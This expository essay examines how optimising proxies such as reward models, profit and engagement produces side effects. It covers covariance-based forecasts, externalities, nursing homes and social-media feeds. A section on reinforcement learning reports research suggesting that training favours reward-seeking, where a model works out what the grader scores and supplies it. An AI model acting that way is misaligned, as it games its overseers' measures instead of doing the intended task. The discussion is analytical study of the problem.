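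Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving under thin-tailed, independent error, so Wang and colleagues go too far in describing the decline as a structural guarantee whenever the reward compresses a richer objective. The repeated declines are better read as evidence that real errors depend on value. For instance, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher errs most on the padded answers that training makes more common.

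*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. The 2022 curves from Gao and colleagues only partly answer this argument, because finding the peak required a *held-out measure*, which records a value the score does not capture and is never used in the optimisation. Their held-out measure was the large model's scores, without which they could not have estimated *a* and *c*. They also advised caution in extrapolating the curves, since their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and a more capable model might do so.

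### The covariance rule

The publisher buys one manuscript and rejects the rest, but a feed or a training run usually keeps many options and changes how common each one is. This lets us follow every trait at once.

Let option *i* start with a share *pᵢ* of the total. It has a score *sᵢ* and some other trait *zᵢ*, which can be anything measurable, such as how false a post is. Selection multiplies each share by e^(*b* × *sᵢ*) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

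*pᵢ*(*b*) = *pᵢ* e^(*b* × *sᵢ*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ* e^(*b* × *sⱼ*).

The number *b* is the optimisation pressure. At *b* = 0 nothing has changed, and as *b* grows the highest-scoring options take over. Differentiating the formula shows that a small increase in *b* changes each share at the rate

*pᵢ*(*b*) × (*sᵢ* − *S*),

where *S* is the average score at that pressure. Options that score above the average gain share, and those below it lose share. To find what happens to the average trait, *Z*, we multiply each of these rates by the option's trait and add them up:

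d*Z*/d*b* = Σᵢ *pᵢ*(*b*) × (*sᵢ* − *S*) × *zᵢ*.

The sum on the right is the covariance of the score and the trait. It is positive if high-scoring options tend to have more of the trait, negative if they tend to have less, and zero if the two are uncorrelated. The covariance of the score with itself is its variance, so the average score rises as long as the options' scores differ.

The equation is exact at every value of *b* if the covariance is recalculated as the shares change. A forecaster knows only the initial covariance, so the *covariance rule* treats it as constant. Under this rule, which applies to weak selection, the predicted change in the average of any trait after pressure *b* is *b* times the trait's initial covariance with the score.

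If value and error are both normal, as in the publisher's first pile, the covariances are the same at any pressure and the rule is exact. The average score rises by 2*b* and the average value by *b*, so half of the gain is again real. If the error has a heavy tail, the sum in the denominator of the first formula is infinite for any positive *b*, so the rule cannot be used.

A small example feed shows how well the forecast works between these extremes. Plain posts make up 70% of it, with an engagement score of 1 and a falsehood rating of 0. Angry posts make up 25%, with a score of 2 and a rating of 0.2. Fabricated posts make up the other 5%, with a score of 3 and a rating of 1, meaning completely false. Average falsehood starts at 0.10. The average score is 1.35 and the average of score times falsehood is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25 − 1.35 × 0.10 = 0.115.

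| Pressure *b* | Plain | Angry | Fabricated | Falsehood predicted | Actual falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.215 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 13% | 35% | 52% | 0.330 | 0.587 |
| 3 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 0.445 | 0.818 |

The rule is almost perfect at *b* = 0.1. At *b* = 3 it still gives the right direction, but it predicts less than half of the actual increase. The covariance starts at 0.115, climbs to 0.27 at *b* = 1 and 0.29 at *b* = 2 as fabricated posts become common, and then falls, because a feed that is mostly fabrications leaves little variation to select on. The rule holds the covariance at 0.115, so its forecast rises in a straight line and just before *b* = 8 passes 1, the maximum possible level of falsehood.

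By *b* = 5, 97% of the feed is fabricated, so almost all of its variety has gone too. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) treats this loss as the main harm of selecting on proxies. Selection removes the variation that a system would need to adapt later, and Tan sees the result in formulaic pop culture, academic work and urban design. The article argues this without measurements, but the mechanism follows from the equation. The loss is also easy to miss, because a platform could monitor the average of every trait it cared about and still not notice that its posts had become alike.

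### The same equation in biology, markets and training

In biology the score is an organism's fitness, or expected number of offspring. Alan Robertson and George Price, working separately between 1966 and 1970, found that if offspring resemble their parents, the average of a trait changes in one generation by

covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves the same identity for a population of training recipes, in which more successful recipes supply more of the next generation. The identity is exact even under strong selection. In the feed, a post's "fitness" at *b* = 1 is e raised to the power of its score, and the identity correctly gives an increase in falsehood of 0.189. But using it requires knowing how much selection multiplied each kind of post, and a forecaster usually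 knows only the scores.

The covariance rule leaves out the second term of Price's full equation, which accounts for differences between copies and their originals. In a feed, that term would cover authors who imitate a successful post and exaggerate it.

Evolutionary economists apply the equation to firms. If each firm's share of an industry grows in proportion to the gap between its profit rate and the industry average, the average of any trait among firms changes in proportion to its covariance with profit. Suppose an industry consists of two paper mills of equal size that reinvest everything they earn. One treats its waste and earns 8% a year, and the other discharges it into the river and earns 10%. After 50 years the polluting mill has 71% of the industry's capital, even if neither owner has changed methods or compared them. Whether more profitable firms actually grow faster is an empirical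 question.

Training a model with the penalty for drift, β × *D*, gives the same formula. The optimum multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), so the pressure *b* is 1/β. If the three kinds of post were the possible answers to a prompt and engagement were the reward, lowering β from 1 to one third would raise falsehood from 0.289 to 0.818. Actual training only approximates this optimum, because developers stop it early and because one set of parameters produces every answer, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others.

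### When even the direction is wrong

In the example, the rule correctly predicts whether falsehood rises or falls at every pressure, because falsehood increases with each step up in score, from 0 to 0.2 to 1. In general, if a trait's average level never falls as the score rises, its covariance with the score cannot become negative at any pressure. A forecaster can check this condition on a sample taken before optimisation begins, but only for scores that occur in the sample.

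Anger in the same feed does not meet the condition. Only the middle group is angry, and its score of 2 is above the starting average of 1.35. The covariance is 0.16, so the rule predicts that the share of angry posts will rise from 25% to 74% at *b* = 3. But the share peaks at 40% at *b* = 1.3, when the average score reaches 2 and angry posts no longer score above it. The share then declines, and past *b* = 2.6 it is lower than at the start. A platform that tested the ranking only at low strength would conclude that it promoted anger, although at full strength it would reduce anger and promote fabrication.

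Covariances can also change because the people or models that produce the options respond to the selection. If angry posts are popular, calm authors may start writing angrily about true events, which makes anger a weaker sign of falsehood. The initial sample contains no information about this response.

Rare behaviour is a further source of error. Suppose the feed also contains a fourth kind of post, an honest prize draw with no falsehood, a score of 10 and an initial share of one in a million. A sample of 10,000 posts would contain no prize draws 99 times out of 100, and including them would barely alter the initial covariance. At *b* = 1 prize draws are still under 0.5% of the feed, but at *b* = 2 they are 93%. Average falsehood is then 0.04, down from 0.10 at the start, although the rule predicted a rise to 0.33. The outcome here is better than predicted, but the rule would equally have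 failed to predict the spread of a rare post that incited violence.

Selection from a fixed list of options can never produce a behaviour that is entirely absent at the start, because selection multiplies each option's share by some number, and a share of zero stays zero. In real systems the list can grow, because people invent new kinds of post, and a model whose parameters have changed may write answers that the original would practically never have written. The covariance rule cannot be applied to a new behaviour until the behaviour has appeared at least once and someone has scored it.

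### Which traits reinforcement learning selects

Researchers have recently begun to study language model training in these terms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. Most arguments about how training changes a model's traits have been qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that would let people compare and test these arguments. They also hope that a developer who knows which pressure spreads an unwanted trait can remove the cause.

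*Physics of RL* hypothesises that training on more varied tasks makes a model more likely to seek reward as such, by working out what will score well and supplying it. In its toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can be made rarer at the start and still dominate by the end if the tasks are made varied enough.

Spreading training across many tasks can favour a general reward-seeking strategy over tricks that each work on only one task. In a simplified example, a trick earns a good score on one task, and a general strategy earns the same score on any task but starts out 1,000 times rarer. If all the training is on that one task, with a pressure of 10 and a score advantage of 1, selection multiplies both by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the general strategy remains 1,000 times rarer. If the same pressure is divided equally among ten tasks, each with its own trick, selection multiplies each trick by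 only e¹, or about 2.7. The general strategy gains from all ten tasks, so it is still multiplied by about 22,000 and ends up about eight times as common as each trick. A developer who looked only at the reward for a single task would have no reason to expect this, because the two approaches score equally well.

The result of this calculation also depends heavily on the starting model. If the general strategy had started out 100,000 times rarer than the tricks, it would have remained uncommon after the same training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this dependence and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics". These arise readily in common forms of reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, so a frequent behaviour gets more chances to earn reward than an equally good but rarer one. Two developers who use the same reward on different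 starting models may therefore get different side effects.

To calculate a covariance, one must first decide which trait to measure. This is fairly easy for a post, but a model's false answers might come from flattery, carelessness or an attempt to satisfy the grader, and these could respond differently to further training. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models by the internal computations that influence their actions, because training strengthens or weakens those computations. If that is right, two models with the same rate of false answers and the same initial covariance could diverge as training pressure rises, and a forecaster who had measured only their answers could not tell them apart.

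## Profit as the metric

Profit has a stronger theoretical defence than watch time or a test score. By the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a market in which firms pursue only profit will, under certain conditions, reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. These conditions are a useful guide to side effects because harm to outsiders and harm to customers arise when different conditions fail.

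### When profit leaves nothing out

The theorem requires a market for everything people care about, so that nobody affects anyone else except through trade. Buyers and sellers must know what they are trading, and none of them can be large enough to influence prices. The theorem also assumes that people are never completely satisfied, so a little more money always lets them buy something they prefer.

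Suppose such a market has settled at prices that balance supply and demand, and someone proposes a rearrangement that would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new purchases must cost more than her income, or she would already have chosen them. Everyone else's must cost at least their full income, because anyone who could be as well off for less would have spent the difference on something better. The proposal therefore costs more than everyone's combined income. That income is the value of people's labour and property plus the profits of firms, and the firms are already earning the highest profit possible at these prices. No production plan could yield goods worth more than that income, so the proposal is impossible.

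Pollution violates the first condition, that everything has a market. People who fish downstream of a paper mill care about clean water, but nobody sells it to them, and the mill pays nothing for using it up. The proof then fails at its first step, because these people could be better off with the same purchases if the river were cleaner. Losses that occur through prices, such as a mill's losses when a rival undercuts it, do not invalidate the theorem. The theorem also does not imply fairness, because an outcome can meet its standard while some people have almost nothing.

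The condition about knowledge protects customers. If they cannot judge quality, a firm can raise its profit by cutting quality, even if it harms no outsiders.

### A tax or a bargain

Pigou's remedy for pollution was to tax it. Suppose a mill can make up to five batches of paper, with a profit of $9,000 on the first, then $7,000, $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000, and each batch does $4,000 of damage to a fishery. Without a tax, the mill makes all five batches. It earns $25,000 and does $20,000 of damage, for a net gain of $5,000. A tax of $4,000 a batch makes the last two unprofitable. The mill then earns $21,000 before tax and does $12,000 of damage, so the net gain rises to $9,000. To set this tax, the state needs to know the damage but not the mill's profits. The fishery still loses $12,000, and it receives nothing unless the state passes on the revenue.

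In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that this approach often led to the wrong result. He said that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the fishery harms the mill, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. If the two sides can bargain at no cost, they will do this themselves, whichever side is legally liable.

The main example in Coase's "The Problem of Social Cost" is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, he has to pay the farmer $3 for keeping it. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, and he loses that offer by keeping it. The third steer therefore costs him $3 under either rule. He will keep two steers if the third is worth $2 to him and three if it is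 worth $4, whichever rule applies, so the law affects only who pays whom.

Bargaining can also produce solutions that a simple compensation rule would not. In another of Coase's cases, the farmer makes a profit of $2 a year from land where cattle do $3 of damage. If the rancher must pay for the damage and the two cannot make a deal, he will give up cattle worth $2.50 to him. With a deal, he can keep the cattle and pay the farmer a little over $2 to leave the land unplanted.

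Galiani's *AI at Your Side* lists the conditions the argument requires: the two sides can talk, a court has clearly assigned the right, and reaching and enforcing a deal costs nothing. Two neighbours may come close to meeting these conditions. But suppose the mill's damage falls on 1,000 households instead of one fishery. Together they would save $8,000 by stopping the last two batches, and the mill would accept anything over $4,000. Each household would save $8 for a payment of about $4, but one household's $4 hardly affects whether the deal goes through, so each does better by leaving the others to pay. Organising the collection alone might cost more than the $4,000 at stake. When pollution spreads across a continent or lasts for a century, most victims will never meet the polluter, and some have not been born.

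### Why one firm cannot stop alone

Even a mill owner who regrets the damage may not be able to afford to stop. Suppose two competing firms each choose between a clean method and a cheaper, polluting one. If both are clean, each earns 10. If only one pollutes, it undercuts its rival and earns 13, while the rival earns 6. If both pollute, neither has an advantage and each earns 8. Each polluter also does 5 of damage to outsiders.

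| Firms that pollute | Profits | Damage to outsiders | Profits minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 + 10 | 0 | 20 |
| One | 13 + 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Both | 8 + 8 | 10 | 6 |

Each firm earns more by polluting, whether its rival stays clean (13 instead of 10) or pollutes (8 instead of 6). Both therefore pollute and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if neither polluted. A firm that stays clean on principle while its rival pollutes earns only 6.

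Compared with the clean outcome, the firms lose 4 between them and outsiders lose 10. Only the outsiders' loss is an externality. The firms' own loss gives both of them a reason to welcome a law that binds them equally. A voluntary agreement is less secure, since either firm could gain 3 by breaking it. If polluting together had earned them 11 each, they would have opposed the law, even though outsiders would still have lost far more than the firms gained.

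A tax equal to the damage solves the problem. With a tax of 5, a firm whose rival stays clean earns 8 by polluting and 10 by staying clean, and a firm whose rival pollutes earns 3 by polluting and 6 by staying clean. Any tax above 3 would stop both firms from polluting. A tax of 2.5 would stop only one, because polluting would still be more profitable for a firm with a clean rival. The result also depends on customers not caring how the firms make their goods. If enough customers would pay extra for the clean product, one firm could stop polluting even if its rival continued.

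### What pollution costs outsiders

Economists can estimate the missing price. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, did this for air pollution from every American industry in 2002. Their model uses wind and chemistry to convert emissions into pollution levels in each county, then estimates the resulting deaths, illness and damage to crops, timber, buildings and views. For each of six pollutants at each of 10,000 sources, they added one ton of emissions, reran the model, recorded the rise in national damage and multiplied it by the tons emitted.

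Most of the damage comes from early deaths, so the total depends on the dollar value placed on reducing the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. Muller and colleagues used this $6 million figure for an average worker and a lower one for older people, who have fewer years left.

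They put the total damage at $184 billion a year. They compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is its sales minus what it spends on materials and other inputs. In seven industries the damage clearly exceeded the value added. The last two columns of the table show how the ratio of damage to value added changes with a value of $2 million per death, or with $6 million at every age.

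| Industry | Damage ($ billion) | Damage ÷ value added | With $2 million | With $6 million at all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste incineration | 4.9 | 6.72 | 2.31 | 16.75 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 | 1.64 | 12.09 |
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 5.63 |
| Livestock | 14.8 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Crops | 15.3 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Road haulage | 9.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

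The assumptions change the estimated damage about sevenfold but hardly affect the ranking of industries. A regulator could therefore be fairly sure which industries to tax first, but much less sure how much to tax them.

A country can be better off with an industry even if the industry's damage exceeds its value added. Sewage works, for example, probably charge less than clean water is worth. If coal-fired power stations had to pay for the damage they cause, electricity prices would rise and the stations would emit less. Muller and colleagues mainly blame weak regulation for the damage from coal. Power stations already needed tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, but the government had issued so many that at most plants a permit cost less than the damage it allowed. Coal caused 2.8 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, when households paid an average of 8.4 cents for electricity.

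Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, applies a later version of the method to the electricity that about 2,800 American data centres used in 2025. He estimates the damage at $24.6 billion, about 80% of it from greenhouse gases. The estimate falls to $9.9 billion if a ton of carbon dioxide is assumed to do $50 of damage instead of $190, and rises to $33.6 billion if the centres are assumed to run closer to full capacity. Nationally, the damage is about 5% of the data-processing industry's output, but in North Dakota it is more than five times the industry's output there. Power stations emit this pollution, so adding these figures to estimates for the power industry would count the same damage twice.

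Estimates for whole companies mostly cover greenhouse gases. Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer multiplied the direct emissions of roughly 15,000 public companies by the social cost of carbon, which is the total present and future damage from emitting one more ton. The University of Mannheim reports that the damage averages about 44% of operating profits but that the median is 3.6%, because a few companies with very large emissions raise the average. Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge that most of the emissions figures are a data provider's estimates, because few companies report their emissions.

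The results also depend on which emissions are attributed to a company. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor compared the cost of American companies' future emissions with their market value. The cost is higher than the market value for 13% of companies if only direct emissions are counted, and for more than 77% if the emissions of suppliers and customers are included. The second method counts the same ton several times, for instance against both the oil producer and the carmaker.

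Marshall Burke and colleagues traced damage to particular emitters in a 2026 study. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Study links past emissions to trillions in future economic damages* gives their estimate for Saudi Aramco, the largest corporate emitter. Emissions from producing and burning its oil between 1988 and 2015 had done $3 trillion of damage by 2020, and could do $64 trillion by 2100 if they stay in the atmosphere. Most of the harm would come long after the oil was sold. Nature Asia (2026) notes that what an emitter owes is a moral and legal question that such figures do not settle. Drivers who burned the oil also benefited from it.

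Governments need such estimates to set a tax or a limit. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency has dropped the monetary cost of air pollution's health effects from its assessments. Anumita Roychowdhury, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, told Health Policy Watch that the calculation now focuses only on industry's compliance costs.

### Bonuses for output

A firm's owners often pursue profit by paying workers for something easier to count. The multitask model predicts that workers will then neglect whatever nobody counts. This is difficult to test because a researcher has to measure quality without the workers knowing.

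*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in five Chinese firms that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The firms inspected products lightly and could not trace a fault to the worker responsible. The researchers offered 126 workers a bonus for output, worth about 40% of base pay, and compared their work with and without it. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every item and noted who had made it. The bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

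Nearly all of the effect came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose output rose 29% and whose defect rate rose 97%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose only 3.7% and defects did not rise significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. Their model implies that these workers had also already shifted effort away from quality. If so, most of the harm from piece rates had happened before the study began, and the small change among these workers is not evidence that piece rates are harmless. The cost of the defects fell on the firms and their customers, so it was not an externality, and the firms could have reduced it by inspecting more carefully.

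Hong and colleagues also review evidence that suggests inspection does help. In an earlier experiment, Hossain and List paid output bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports on time. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

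Teachers are a harder case, since nobody can inspect everything a child learns. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, looked for displacement in rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and found little sign of it. According to Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), the experiment covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils. The researchers randomly assigned the schools to individual bonuses, group bonuses, extra resources or no change. The bonuses depended on how much pupils' test scores improved. An early draft, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, reports gains of 0.19 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.12 in language.

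Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, but the tests included both kinds. Their improvement in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus is stronger evidence against displacement. Children who read and calculate better may find other subjects easier, so the tasks may not have competed. The incentive was also much weaker than in the Chinese factories, averaging 3% of annual pay, and outsiders ran the tests, so teachers had less opportunity to drill the answers as the Texarkana contractors did. The experiment did not vary these features separately, so it does not show which of them prevented displacement. It also does not show what happened to qualities that no test covered, such as curiosity.

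### Private equity in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years, so they have a strong incentive to raise the companies' profits quickly. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when such firms bought 1,674 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, using the records of 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

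In a simple comparison that adjusted for lasting differences between nursing homes and for local trends, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points after a purchase. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of any harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used patients' tendency to choose a home nearby. Some patients live closer to a private equity home than to any other, for reasons that should have little to do with their health. If their death rate is higher than other patients' only after the purchase, the new ownership is the likely cause. This method showed that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average risk. Across all stays in such homes, that amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

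The method depends on the unprovable assumption that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home. But distance was almost unrelated to patients' recorded health, and the researchers found no comparable effect in the years before a purchase. The estimate strictly applies to patients who choose a home because it is near, though a further analysis gave a similar average for all patients and suggested that some benefited slightly.

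Changes in care make the increase in deaths more plausible. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, which may be why the increase came mainly from lower-risk patients, who depend more on everyday care. Interest payments more than tripled, while reported net income did not change.

Most of this harm fell on the homes' own patients, so under the narrow definition it is not an externality. It persisted because another condition of the welfare theorem failed. Patients and their families find it hard to judge care, and earlier research found that they respond little to published quality ratings. Government programmes, not patients, provide about 75% of an average home's revenue, and quality fell mainly in homes that relied heavily on Medicare. Outsiders may also have been harmed. Taxpayers paid more because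 Medicare bills per stay rose by 8% on the distance-based estimate, and sicker patients may have had more trouble finding a place if the homes were turning them away.

Other researchers have found less harm. Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method on five chains in Ohio and saw little decline in quality, but they studied long-term residents and did not examine deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity ownership increased nurse availability where competition between homes was strong and reduced it where competition was weak. A forecast based only on the owners' incentives would therefore have been wrong about the direction of the effect in some places.

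## Engagement as the metric

Social media companies earn most of their money by selling their users' attention to advertisers, so their profit depends on how long people stay and how often they come back. A company cannot yet observe either when it chooses the next post to show someone, so it relies on actions it can record within seconds or minutes, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time, known together as *engagement*. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, call predicted engagement the dominant basis for ranking, although platforms differ in what they predict. Facebook and Instagram estimate how likely a user is to tap or watch, while TikTok aims for time spent in the app and continued use.

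### How a feed turns predictions into an order

When a user opens a ranked feed, software first collects candidate posts. X, formerly Twitter, takes about half of its recommended posts from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates the probability that this user will like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, filters out some posts and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Whatever the user does next becomes training data for later predictions.

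In the spring of 2023, Twitter published the weights it gave to the ten kinds of engagement it was predicting. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a complaint, such as a request to see less from the author, had a weight of −74. The table applies four of these weights to two invented posts.

| Action | Weight | Probability, recipe | Probability, political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
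| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 2% |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Complaint | −74 | 0% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.066** | **0.144** |

The insult scores more than twice as high as the recipe, although half as many readers would like it, because an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The insult would score below the recipe only if more than about one reader in 500 complained, but most people who dislike a post scroll past it.

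### Wanting one more post

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only what they do. Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next post whenever the current one appeals to it. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when the impulsive self loses interest.

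Let *v* be the average value of a post to the thoughtful self, and *W* what the same time would be worth elsewhere. After each post, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self wants more with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of posts in a session is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected net benefit to the thoughtful self is

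(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the posts up to the point where the thoughtful self would stop. The second covers the posts the user watches after that, each of which wastes time worth *W*. The table gives four feeds with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
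| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from five posts to eight, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can adjust only moreishness, engagement is highest where the user's net benefit is zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit altogether. The platform cannot detect the falling benefit from return visits, because in the model people keep coming back until the benefit turns negative.

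Content that is hard to stop consuming can also be good. Suppose *v* rises steadily from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 before falling to zero, while sessions keep lengthening, from 5 posts to more than 14. Finding the peak would take a held-out measure, as with over-optimised reward models. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little additional data, such as survey answers, could help. Their conclusions depend on treating the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones, and a user who enjoyed a long session might disagree.

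More accurate predictions would not solve the problem, because even a perfect forecast of how many posts someone will watch does not show whether they will be glad to have watched them. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue more generally, in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, that accuracy does not translate directly into better outcomes for people.

Users can try to correct the feed by ignoring what they regret watching, but this takes some discipline. In a model from *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user has to ignore the more absorbing kind of content often enough that she no longer spends more time on it, on average, than on the other kind. If gossip holds her for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, she must ignore gossip more than two thirds of the time. This is even harder if many other users like gossip, because their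 behaviour determines the feed she starts with.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with its users' own judgements. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

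Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and, among political tweets, more hostility to the other side (0.24). Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. They also reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotion in general, not only unpleasant emotions.

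Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the tweets each person was shown by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A metric based on satisfaction can therefore please readers and still leave hostility toward other people in place. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with many more might find civil posts from opponents that readers would welcome.

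### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook revised its metric, changing its News Feed to favour posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions". The company had concluded from evidence that passively scrolling and watching videos could be bad for people's well-being, while interacting with friends could be good for it. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021 show a further motive. Staff had noticed that users were commenting and posting less, and worried that this would continue.

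According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the documents, the new system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. The score rose further if the people involved were close. Facebook's data scientists later warned that the change was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had responded by attacking their opponents more. One party in Poland estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%. If that estimate is right, the metric changed what people wrote as well as which posts others saw. The covariance rule leaves out the change in what people wrote.

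Most of this evidence is correlations or the impressions of people with a stake in the matter. A later change is more informative. The Washington Post reported that in September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before. Facebook could therefore have avoided at least part of the harm with little loss of engagement.

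Outside evidence on the 2018 change is thinner. *Ranking for Engagement*, by Fabrizio Germano, Vicenç Gómez and Francesco Sobbrio, found in Italian survey data that political polarisation rose after the change. Italy also held a general election that March, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the feed. An experiment in 2020 tested one part of the mechanism by removing all reshared posts from some users' feeds. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that this cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31% and political news by more than half. Participants knew less about the news as a result, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

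### Switching the ranking off, and on

That experiment was part of a large project by university researchers and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. In the project's best-known study, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

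Facebook participants given a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the site than those who kept the ranked feed. The ranked-feed group spent 73% more time there than the average American user, while the chronological group spent 37% more. Some of the difference went to competitors. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people with chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

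Without the ranked feed, uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43%, but political posts rose by 15% and posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6% of the feed, rose by 69%. That last rise was probably because Facebook's ranking had deliberately demoted some of these sources. Yet after three months Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Other experiments in the project did not change people's views either. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and another, reported in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%.

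These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking make individual users much more hostile to their opponents. They are weaker evidence about what ranking does to a whole society, because the participants' friends still had ranked feeds and kept passing on what they found there, and writers had no reason to change their style for a small group of readers. Joseph Bak-Coleman and other critics have pointed out that Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the comparison group did not have the usual feed throughout. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that a chronological feed is a poor alternative because people have joined groups and followed pages on the assumption that software will sort the results.

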